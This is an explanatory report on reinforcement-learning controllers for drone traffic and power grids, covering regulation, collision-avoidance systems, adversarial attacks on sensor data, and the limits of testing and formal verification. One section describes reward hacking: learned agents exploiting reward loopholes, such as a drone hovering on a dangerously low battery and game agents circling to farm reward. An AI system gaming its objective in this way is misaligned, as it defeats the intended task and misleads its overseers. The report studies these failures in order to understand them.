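A near-collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of a crewed aircraft. According to Klang, the ASTM standard for detect and avoid allows a ratio of up to 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast and 0.30 for those that don't. The system may therefore fail to prevent up to 18 or 30, respectively, of every 100 near-collisions that would happen without it.

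No such target exists yet for encounters between two drones. ASTM (2025) defines a way to measure how well a system prevents drone-to-drone collisions, but leaves the required level of safety to future work. Drones also have trouble detecting each other. US rules generally stop them from broadcasting ADS-B, partly because so many drones could saturate the frequency, and the range of their identification signals varies greatly. Delivery drones therefore rely mostly on strategic deconfliction to stay apart. The RL studies described earlier address a real gap in the tactical layer, but they assume position data that drones often can't get from each other today.

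### The American rules are still unfinished

The FAA approves flights beyond the pilot's sight through waivers and exemptions. GAO counted more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

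Under the proposal summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies called automated data service providers would keep drones separated, and the FAA would approve and regulate them. Operators could be their own providers, as they can now. Larger operators would need a flight coordinator to oversee flights and intervene if necessary, but the coordinator wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones one operation could fly at once. Software could therefore make the routine decisions, with a person available to step in.

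The most disputed part is who gives way. Drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft, except for aircraft that broadcast their position, aircraft taking off or landing, and aircraft in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way, according to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the question for 14 days in January. The outcome affects any automatic controller, learned or not. If nearly all aircraft broadcast their position, avoiding them is a geometry problem, but if many don't, safety depends on cameras and microphones and on the machine learning that interprets their signals.

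The FAA has started using AI to process drone waivers faster, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). This AI has no part in controlling traffic.

### Europe and China

The European Union has had a general rule for longer. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, lets member states designate U-space airspace, where drone operators must use four services:

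- Network identification shares each drone's identity and position during the flight.
- Geo-awareness tells operators about airspace restrictions.
- Flight authorisation checks a plan against other plans and approves or rejects it.
- Traffic information warns operators about other aircraft nearby.

Member states can add weather information and conformance monitoring. Providers need a certificate, which is a stricter requirement than the American letter of acceptance. The system does not require learning. Authorisation follows a fixed rule that gives precedence to the earliest request among flights of equal priority. In flight, the traffic service only provides information, and the operator has to act on any warning.

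U-space is still not common, although a regulation for it exists. Unmanned Airspace reports that an industry task force listed priorities for speeding up its introduction and suggested how the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency could better support member states.

China's national drone regulations, in force since January 2024, leave flight approval to the air traffic authorities. Operators normally apply by noon on the day before a flight in controlled airspace, while small drones can fly without an application in designated areas below 120 m. Shenzhen has been developing a city platform, the Smart Integrated Lower Airspace System (SILAS), to coordinate low-altitude flights. Descriptions of SILAS as an intelligent operating system for the city's sky are partly promotional and omit the method behind its decisions. There is no clear public evidence that it uses RL. Its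 planned capacity also doesn't show how many flights it has managed safely.

### The nearest relatives of RL in real airspace

RL has controlled aircraft in service, but it did not have to manage traffic. Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise or descend, so steering it meant finding a height where the wind blew in the right direction. In *Nature* in 2020, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described an RL controller trained in simulation, with random variations in the wind data to prepare it for imperfect forecasts. It controlled real balloons in closed loop, and in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm.

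An RL controller's mistakes were easier to correct with the balloons than they would be with drones. A bad decision usually meant that a balloon drifted away from its target area, and the controller had time to bring it back. Two drones that meet head-on may have only seconds to avoid a collision. NASA takes part in the Texas evaluation, but the RL program for tactical deconfliction that Yarramreddy and colleagues built at NASA ran only in simulation.

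ACAS X, which computes its advice by dynamic programming, is much closer to use on drones. Its variants are at different stages:

| Variant | Intended for | Advises or acts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Advises pilots | Completed flight tests and an operational evaluation |
| ACAS Xu | Larger drones | Advised remote pilots in the 2026 tests | Flight trials with prototype equipment |
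| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Can support automatic avoidance | Standard complete; adaptation for routine use at an early stage |

The ACAS Xu trials took place near airports, where drones have to fit in with small aircraft circling to land. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that the system alerted remote pilots to other aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their positions, and recommended manoeuvres. For small drones, the design standard has been ready since late 2022, but MITRE's *RD 100 Award winners* says the FAA still had to develop policy and procedures for it. FAA officials told GAO that adapting ACAS for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was in its early stages. The FAA has asked which radio link drones should use to exchange positions, since the system can't avoid a drone it doesn't detect.

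Real flights can reveal problems that simulation misses, even when engineers have computed a system's logic in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in its operational evaluation. The flights showed that the traffic-alert logic needed updating and the software for tracking other aircraft needed further adjustment. No one has yet published a comparable test of an RL controller for drone traffic.

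## How do learned controllers fail?

Very few RL controllers run in everyday service, so nearly all documented failures come from simulation. Researchers can repeat a simulated run and change one thing at a time, which helps them find causes but doesn't show how often a failure would happen in practice. In every case below, the software acted in closed loop inside a simulator. All the cases involve RL except a competition entry and a RAND study, which help identify weaknesses unrelated to learning.

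### A score that is not the goal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In its drone example, a drone earns reward by hovering near the users it serves while its battery runs dangerously low. More formally, a reward has a loophole if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected reward $J_R$ and lowers the true goal $J_G$:

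$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi)$$

The Jiangsu voltage reward had such a loophole on paper, since it could favour a slight violation over a secure grid.

The best-documented case on the grid comes from the 2026 AI4REALNET competition, and people designed it deliberately. The simulated attacker had a hidden schedule for each of three regions and a list of lines it could disconnect there, 22 in all. When an attack was due, the software cancelled it if any listed line in the region was already out of service. After cancelling an attack, the software didn't reset the countdown, so the next attacks came due and were cancelled in turn, until none were left.

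Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one listed line disconnected in each region. They chose lines whose loss would put little stress on the rest of the grid. Over 764 practice runs, the controller faced 62 attacks with this tactic and 2,378 without it.

With the device, the controller avoided 97% of the attacks but completed only 27 more runs, 706 compared with 679. It completed 60 runs only with the device and 33 only without it. An open line cannot carry power, and the controller opened these lines without first simulating whether it was safe. Krame Kadurha and colleagues write that the attack counts measure exposure, not the ability to withstand an attack, and warn that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the lost redundancy.

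A trained policy could find the same loophole without anyone intending it. The team also ran a simple controller that only reconnects lines, which is normally sensible after a fault. It was attacked 3,513 times, compared with 1,226 for doing nothing, and completed fewer runs (92 against 152), because each reconnection made a region open to attack again. A policy trained under this rule would tend to earn less reward after reconnecting a line, so it could learn to leave lines open without any information about the rule. Nobody has shown this happening in the competition, but *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) lists several comparable loopholes that RL programs have found in games. In a hide-and-seek game with no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. In some Atari games, programs went round in circles to collect the same small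 reward repeatedly.

The usual remedy is to correct the reward once somebody notices the problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, trained a policy to control voltage with 17 mechanically adjusted transformers. When the reward ignored wear, the policy adjusted all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. When the researchers added a bonus for each transformer left alone, the policy made fewer adjustments and still controlled the voltage reliably. Correcting the reward works only for side effects that somebody measures, which is why the textbook recommends recording the real task metrics separately from the reward. For the competition, Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest attackers that adapt their timing and targets, but they haven't tested any.

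Conventional automation has the same weakness. The entry that held lines open had no learned policy. Because people wrote the rule, their paper describes it as a named procedure, which a reviewer can read and switch off. In a neural network, a reviewer would notice the same behavior only if they thought to count open lines.

### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between the simulator a policy trained in and the real system. The simulator may have the wrong electrical data for a line, leave out equipment, or use an outdated layout.

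Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters for voltage control and found surprisingly few failures. They used models with 14 and 200 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect) and a much larger model of the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States, which is run by ISO New England, the employer of some of the researchers.

The first test used policies trained on faulty versions of the two smaller models and ran them on the accurate versions. The faults were in impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current. One version had an 8% error on one line, another a 20% error on one line, and a third random errors of up to 20% on every line. On the 200-bus model, policies trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous settings, still corrected the voltage, usually in a single step. They were less effective at the secondary aim of reducing energy losses.

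The second test changed the grid's layout. The researchers trained a SAC policy on the ISO New England model with 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten new outages across 5,000 scenarios. The policy corrected every voltage violation in one step.

These results are good evidence that a trained policy can still work after some changes to a grid, but their scope is narrow. The accurate model was itself a simulator. To make the ISO New England model manageable, the team merged points connected only by circuit breakers, which reduced about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 and removed much of the detail of substation wiring. Voltage control may also tolerate errors well. In Jiangsu, random settings solved most cases within about twelve attempts, so a policy trained on a slightly inaccurate model of the grid still has many good settings available. Topology control may not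 hold up as well, because one wrong switch can overload a line.

Low-voltage networks, which supply homes, leave less room for error. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), at RWTH Aachen University and the energy company E.ON, studied a controller for these networks in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*. They used the layout of a real German network with invented future demand. The controller reduces solar output, car charging and heat pump use when voltages or line loadings go outside their limits, but it can measure and control only 10% of the connection points. A random forest, a supervised-learning method that combines many decision trees, first estimates whether there is a violation anywhere in the network. If so, an RL policy sets how much power to cut.

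The researchers then added random errors to the measurements and, separately, trained the controller on a model whose line data had errors with a standard deviation of about 5%.

| Test condition | Reduction in total violation | Cases still in violation | Violations the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and measurements | 98.9% | 60 | 4 (0.3%) |
| Accurate model, half the expected measurement error | 98.9% | 65 | 10 (0.7%) |
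| Wrong line data in training | 79.6% | 301 | 119 (9.2%) |

Even with the full expected measurement error, the reduction was 98.8%. Measurement errors change from one reading to the next and partly cancel out, while a wrong model is wrong in the same way every time, and training builds that mistake into the policy. The voltage drop along a line is roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \frac{RP + XQ}{V}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power, and $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance. Suppose the voltage may drop by at most 10%, and the real drop is 10.4%. (The numbers are invented.) If the model's $R$ and $X$ are 5% too low, it calculates a drop of 9.9%, and the controller learns that this situation is fine. Something similar apparently happened in the study. The faulty model gave voltages that were too high, so the controller learned to cut too little power. Most of the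 missed and unsolved cases were close to the limit, as in this example, but in one group the controller did nothing about fairly serious violations.

The 79.6% figure may depend a lot on luck, because it seems to come from a single random set of line errors. Errors in the other direction might have made the controller cut too much power, which is costly but safer.

A 5% error did more harm here than errors of up to 20% did in the work by Shi and colleagues, probably because this controller has measurements from so few places. A controller that measures a low voltage directly doesn't need an accurate model to detect the problem, but this one has to infer the voltage at most homes from measurements elsewhere.

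Hoppe and colleagues tried a separate detector as a remedy, and it clearly helped when the line data were accurate. A single policy that both detected and corrected violations, given the same amount of training, reduced them by only 90.9%. When the line data were wrong, however, the detector itself became a weak point, because the RL policy never acts on a violation that the detector misses. The researchers suggest recalibrating the model or retraining the policy during operation, and they have not yet tested changes in the network's layout.

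Conventional optimisation also needs accurate line data, and it usually assumes complete measurements. Hoppe and colleagues found that their controller cut less than twice as much power as an optimiser that had both. They didn't run the optimiser with the faulty data, so it is unclear which method's performance would have dropped more.

### Disturbed and manipulated inputs

An attacker can damage the grid itself or falsify the data that a controller receives.

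The best-known work on physical damage is *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), though it is now mostly of historical interest. In it, Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked RL programs that had won L2RPN competitions in 2020. They used RL to train an attacker that could cut one line every 50 steps and received a higher reward when the grid program's reward was lower. They then trained one of the winners further while it was under attack, a method called adversarial training. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout on a 36-substation grid. A full run was 864 steps, or three days.

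| Extra training of the grid program | No attack | Random line cuts | Cuts aimed at heavily loaded lines | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Against random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Against the trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Adversarial training extended the grid's survival under the trained attacker from about four hours to about 28, a large improvement, though the grid still blacked out on the second day. The program also did better with no attack, presumably because it had trained on harder situations. The choice of attacker in training matters a great deal, since training against random cuts made the program more vulnerable to the trained attacker.

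Keeping a policy secret is not enough to protect it. An attacker trained against one program also worked against another that it had not trained against, cutting that program's survival from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, and these are the same for every controller on that grid. Conventional automation shares the problem for the same reason, which is also why N-1 security exists. The study included no conventional controller, so it can't show whether RL is worse. Progress since then seems limited. In 2025 experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, RL programs still struggled under attack on a 14-substation grid.

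Falsified data can do harm while every line is intact. The attacker looks for small changes that do the most damage. Suppose the controller receives readings $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and estimates a value $V$ for the situation, and the attacker can shift reading $i$ by at most $\kappa_i$. To a first approximation, the false readings that make the situation look worst are

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i - \kappa_i\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\right)$$

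The attacker shifts each reading as far as possible in the direction that lowers $V$, for a total drop of about $\sum_i \kappa_i\,|\partial V/\partial s_i|$. If there are 100 readings and each can lower $V$ by 0.01, the attacker lowers it by 1. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and typically change $V$ by about 0.1. A controller that passes tests with random noise may therefore still fail under a deliberate attack.

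Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, used repeated steps of this kind to push an RL voltage controller on a simulated distribution network toward the action with the lowest estimated value. They made the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knew the controller's policy completely. Falsifying voltage readings by at most 10% of nominal raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437. A simpler, single-step attack caused 3,000 violations but reduced the controller's reward more, so judging the danger by reward alone would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. Chung and Zhang report that adversarial training kept the voltage stable. They also consider conventional voltage control vulnerable, because its designers usually prepare for random disturbances rather than planned ones.

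For topology control, the timing of an attack turned out to be very important. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an existing RL program on the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, with 35 runs of up to four weeks. They meant it as a model for software that advises control-room operators, although in the test its choices took effect directly. They tried three kinds of false data:

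- **Random faults** set a reading to zero or changed it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. In most tests, the program kept over 90% of its normal reward and survival time.
- **A calculated attack at every step** shifted readings by up to 10%, which earlier research had found too small for the control room's data checks to detect. It changed fewer than two decisions in every 1,000 steps and did little harm.
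- **An attacker trained with RL** chose when to strike and what to falsify. It changed about 53 decisions per 1,000 steps, and reward and survival both fell below 30% of normal.

An attacker who altered about one decision in 19 could cause most of the damage. The trained attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. Ordinary data checks might well catch such values, so the result probably overstates the danger to a real control room. Tjhay and colleagues didn't test a defence.

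Drones are more exposed to false data because they have fewer independent sources. A small drone gets its own position from GPS and its neighbours' positions from their broadcasts, which also rely on GPS. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that signal reflections from buildings cause errors of 10 to 60 m, and that GPS spoofing (sending false signals) has succeeded 5% to 40% of the time in field tests.

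Zongo and colleagues trained an RL policy to adjust drones' speeds on two simulated routes that cross and later merge. During training, they replaced some observations with the worst-case version given by the formula above. They still based the reward on the true positions, which a simulator always has, and added a penalty for acting differently on true and false data. Collisions stayed near zero with up to 35% of observations corrupted, and the policy did better than one trained without these changes. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the share of corrupted observations.

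The main assumption is that each error stays within a fixed bound, based on ordinary GPS errors in cities. A spoofer who moves a drone's apparent position by several hundred metres would exceed that bound. Simpler methods also have trouble with wrong positions. MVP, the geometric method, did worse than RL in the study of position errors by NLR and TU Delft. Zongo and colleagues point out that control barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a system within safe limits, often need true positions.

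### Many controllers at once

A controller that works well alone may do badly when others act on the same system. On the simulated 118-substation grid, for example, policies that each controlled one zone overloaded lines in other zones.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied what might happen as more companies on a grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model from game theory, which doesn't use RL. The "operators" in it are power generators and load aggregators (companies that buy electricity for groups of consumers), not control rooms. They take turns to decide how much to produce or consume, and everyone loses if supply and demand don't match. A player chooses action $a$ with probability

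$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $T$ sets how reliably the player picks the best option. Players with AI could choose from every possible action, while players without it could only make small changes to what they were already doing.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with one to twelve AI players of each type. With a few AI players, total welfare rose and remained fairly stable. With more, it rose faster at first, but more runs then fell into a much worse state, from which they rarely recovered.

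The formula helps to explain why. Suppose each poor action is about 22,000 times less likely than the best one (an invented number). A player with ten poor actions picks one about 0.05% of the time, and a player with 1,000 does so about 4% of the time. The mistake can also be much bigger when a player isn't limited to small changes, and the next player may be unable to make up for it. The players without AI can't change their output or consumption far enough in one turn. The model doesn't represent confusion, although RAND writes in a popular account of the work that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

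The result depends heavily on how the model defines AI. Its AI players have more options but are no better at avoiding bad ones. When Tapia and colleagues instead made them faster, more reliably connected or better at picking the best action, the system didn't slide into the worse state. In the original model, every player could choose from the full range of options, and RAND's copy of that model also slid into the worse state. Any large group of players with wide choices and occasional errors therefore has this weakness, whatever software they use. Limiting the AI players to small changes made the system stable again, but welfare was lower than with a few unrestricted AI players. The working paper doesn't model overloaded lines or cascades, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results. The result justifies further study but provides very little evidence about how RL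 controllers would behave on a real grid.

The two simulated delivery fleets over Dallas are a more direct test, because their drones really did use RL. Sharifi and colleagues recorded which drones were involved in each near-collision:

| Drones | Policies | Near-collisions within a company, per episode | Between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A has better drones | Rules and rules | 0.50 | 0.25 |
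| Company A has better drones | RL and RL | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Same drones | Rules and rules | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Same drones | RL and RL | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Learning removed most near-collisions between drones of the same company, which share a policy. It reduced those between drones of different companies much less, and hardly at all when the drones were identical. Most of the remaining near-collisions were therefore between drones whose policies had been trained separately.

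Sharifi and colleagues also asked whether the outcome was fair. Their measure compares the average flight times $T_A$ and $T_B$:

$$F = 100\% \times \frac{\min(T_A, T_B)}{\max(T_A, T_B)}$$

| Policies of companies A and B | Fairness, A has better drones | Fairness, same drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | 82.4% | 100% |
| RL and RL | 80.8% | 98.4% |
| RL and rules | 86.5% | 91.9% |

They conclude that the interactions favour the company with better drones. The company with weaker drones took about 24% longer when both used RL, but it took 21% longer when both used rules, so learning added little to the gap. The weaker drones are slower, with a top speed of 30 m/s against 45 m/s. On an empty route of 10.3 km, they would need 5.7 minutes and the better drones 3.8, which is a fairness of only 67%. Traffic narrowed the gap, so these figures don't show that the policies discriminated against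 the weaker fleet.

The results for identical drones are more worrying because speed can't explain them. When one company used RL and the other used rules, the RL company's flights took 9% longer. If cautious policies lose time to less cautious ones, each company has a commercial reason to train its drones to give way less. Sharifi and colleagues call for conflict management that accounts for fairness, but they haven't tested any.

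## What can testing and proof establish?

Researchers found the failures described so far by searching for them while running controllers in simulators. Anyone deciding whether to use a controller also needs to know how often it will fail in ways nobody has looked for. Testing can put an upper limit on that rate. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of failure, but only within the model the proof uses.

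### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has a fixed probability $p$ of failing dangerously in any given hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through $n$ hours without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

After a clean test, a high value of $p$ is implausible, because such an unreliable controller would probably have failed. The usual convention is to reject every $p$ that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The limit lies where $e^{-np} = 0.05$, which gives $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so with 95% confidence

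$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about $3/n$ per hour, with 95% confidence. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support the claim that the controller fails less than about once in 333 hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the test has to be more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

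Civil aviation often requires a critical system to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 airliners meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from that system alone, and each airliner has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 10,000 drones, each flying 8 hours a day, would need about 103 years to accumulate them.

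The length of the test depends on the target. In 38 days, the same fleet could show a rate below one in a million hours. A laxer target might be reasonable for some small drones because they carry no passengers, but the test itself would expose people on the ground to an unproven controller.

Gathering enough evidence is harder for a transmission system operator (TSO) because it has only one grid. To show that a controller causes a blackout less than once in ten years, it would need about 30 years of operation without the controller causing one. Other TSOs' experience would help only a little, since their grids differ and a policy trained for one grid may not even be usable on another.

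In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers ran 10,000 copies around the clock, they would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't overcome the method's limits. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. The total running time was 22 times the average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th, so each improvement required more testing than the last. Frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Both papers are about hand-written software,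 but the arithmetic applies equally to a learned controller.

### What retraining does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that hours of testing are independent and that test conditions match those in service. Both assumptions can easily fail. Ten thousand drones over one city share the same weather, satellite signals and software, so an hour of their flying may provide much less evidence than 10,000 hours spread over different days and places. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to transfer it to another. A grid adds wind farms, solar parks and data centres every year, so by the end of a 30-year test it would be very different from the grid on which the test began.

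The software also has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except by running it for a long time. Retraining is a bigger change than most repairs because it can alter every weight in a neural network. Engineers updated the Jiangsu voltage controller twice a week, for example, so each version was in use for about 84 hours, or 1,000 decisions. Even with no failures, that shows only that the current version fails in less than 0.3% of decisions, or less often than about once every 28 hours. Testing each new version on old snapshots would be sensible, but it would provide only simulation evidence.

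### Simulating rare events

A simulator can compress decades into days. The 2026 competition entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues needed about five hours of computing for 208 simulated weeks, so it could get through 30 simulated years in about a day and a half. (It would not pass the test, since it lost the grid in 19 of those weeks, under deliberately harsh conditions.)

Engineers can also test a controller systematically against a list of emergencies. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) tested an RL program in closed loop on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The tests started from every combination of one to five line outages, raised demand by 25% and let a simulated opponent keep cutting lines. Runs lasted at most 100 steps. With no controller, the grid lasted an average of 70 steps after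 one outage and about one step after five. With the RL program, it lasted an average of 95 steps after one outage and 99 after five.

That is a large improvement, but an average is the wrong measure for N-1 security because it can hide a single outage that blacks out the grid. An average of 95.1 steps over 20 single outages leaves 98 steps missing in total. The same total would result if losing one line blacked out the grid almost immediately and the other 19 runs were perfect. The paper doesn't report the single-outage results by line, so it is unclear whether this happened.

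A complete list is impossible when the danger comes from a rare mixture of weather, demand and faults. **Importance sampling** makes rare conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $g(x)$ is their probability in the altered simulator, the estimated failure probability from $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

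In an invented example, a blackout happens only when two particular lines fail in the same hour, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, the blackout has a probability of one in 100 million per hour, and ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce it once. If the simulation instead makes each line fail in 10% of runs, both fail in about 100 of 10,000 runs. Each of those 100 runs is given a weight of $(0.0001/0.1)^2$, or one in a million, to correct for the raised failure rates. The estimated probability is then $100 \times 10^{-6} / 10{,}000 = 10^{-8}$, which is correct to within about 10%.

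**Adaptive stress testing** searches for the most likely way a system could fail. A search program chooses disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and turns by other aircraft. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses reward for choosing unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find plausible accidents first. The search program often uses RL itself, even when the system under test doesn't. A successful search gives engineers an example of a failure to study, but not a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no failures exist.

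For aircraft, engineers use **encounter models**, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft move when they come near each other, usually based on radar records. They simulate only these encounters and skip the uneventful hours:

$$\text{collisions per hour} = \text{encounters per hour} \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{encounter})$$

The simulation supplies the last factor, and the number of encounters has to come from traffic data. Little such data exists for delivery drones at the densities companies are planning, and models of crewed aircraft may not describe how drones fly.

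All three methods save computing time, but none corrects the simulator. In the example with two lines, suppose that both hang on the same towers and a storm brings them down together once in 100,000 hours. The true blackout rate is then 1,000 times the estimate, and more runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt has therefore shifted to whether the test software is right, including the part that decides what counts as a failure. For example, a grid simulator that moves in five-minute steps cannot reproduce a 90-second cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal, so it could record no failure where the real grid would have blacked out.

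### What a verifier checks

A proof covers every input in a range, including those that were never tested. Researchers have studied such proofs most closely for ACAS Xu, the dynamic-programming system for larger drones.

The original table for its turn advice took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 600 million numbers, but these still needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) used supervised learning to train a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes.

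The network had to preserve the ranking of the advisories as well as their scores. The top two scores are often nearly tied, so a tiny error can change the advice. Trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network matched the table's turn advice only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they could change the ranking, and agreement rose to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, apparently because it smoothed out the jumps between table entries. This is encouraging, but the network's advice still differs from the table's in many states.

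A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each takes five numbers (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. A verifier is a program that takes such a network $f$, a range of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$, and asks whether

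$$\exists\, x \in X \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in Y$$

If the answer is yes, it produces the offending input. If the answer is no, the property holds for the whole range.

The difficulty comes from the network's units, each of which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for some weighted sum $z$. A tiny invented network shows why. Let

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose $y$ must never exceed 1. Each term can be as large as 1, so a quick calculation gives only $y \le 2$, which proves nothing. The verifier can then split the range at zero. For positive $x$ the second term is 0, for negative $x$ the first is 0, and in both cases $y \le 1$. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, and splitting on every one would create up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

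Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and so NP-hard like topology optimisation. Their verifier avoids most of the splits by postponing each one until it is really necessary. They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
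| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held for all |
| Consistent advice in a given region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Held |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
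| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, which the property wrongly failed to allow for. The failure in the last row was real, and the team planned to retrain that network. One proof took 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its answers are strictly guaranteed.

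### One safe decision is not a safe flight

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. The drone may still collide, because it can turn the wrong way or too late. Avoiding a collision is a property of the whole flight. If $F$ describes how the aircraft move in one second, the requirement is

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, f(s_t)), \qquad s_t \notin \text{Collision} \ \text{ for every } t \text{ and every start } s_0$$

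Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this for the 45 networks. They made everything easy for the system: perfect sensors, advice followed instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all near-collisions (aircraft within 500 feet of each other) into about 1.3 million small groups.
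2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those positions, rounded to a grid, and keep the ones where the advice leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no positions are left, which proves that group safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that the system had every chance to act and still failed.

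The search usually found an unsafe flight in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still occurred. In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have been safe with the system switched off, but the system turned it back.

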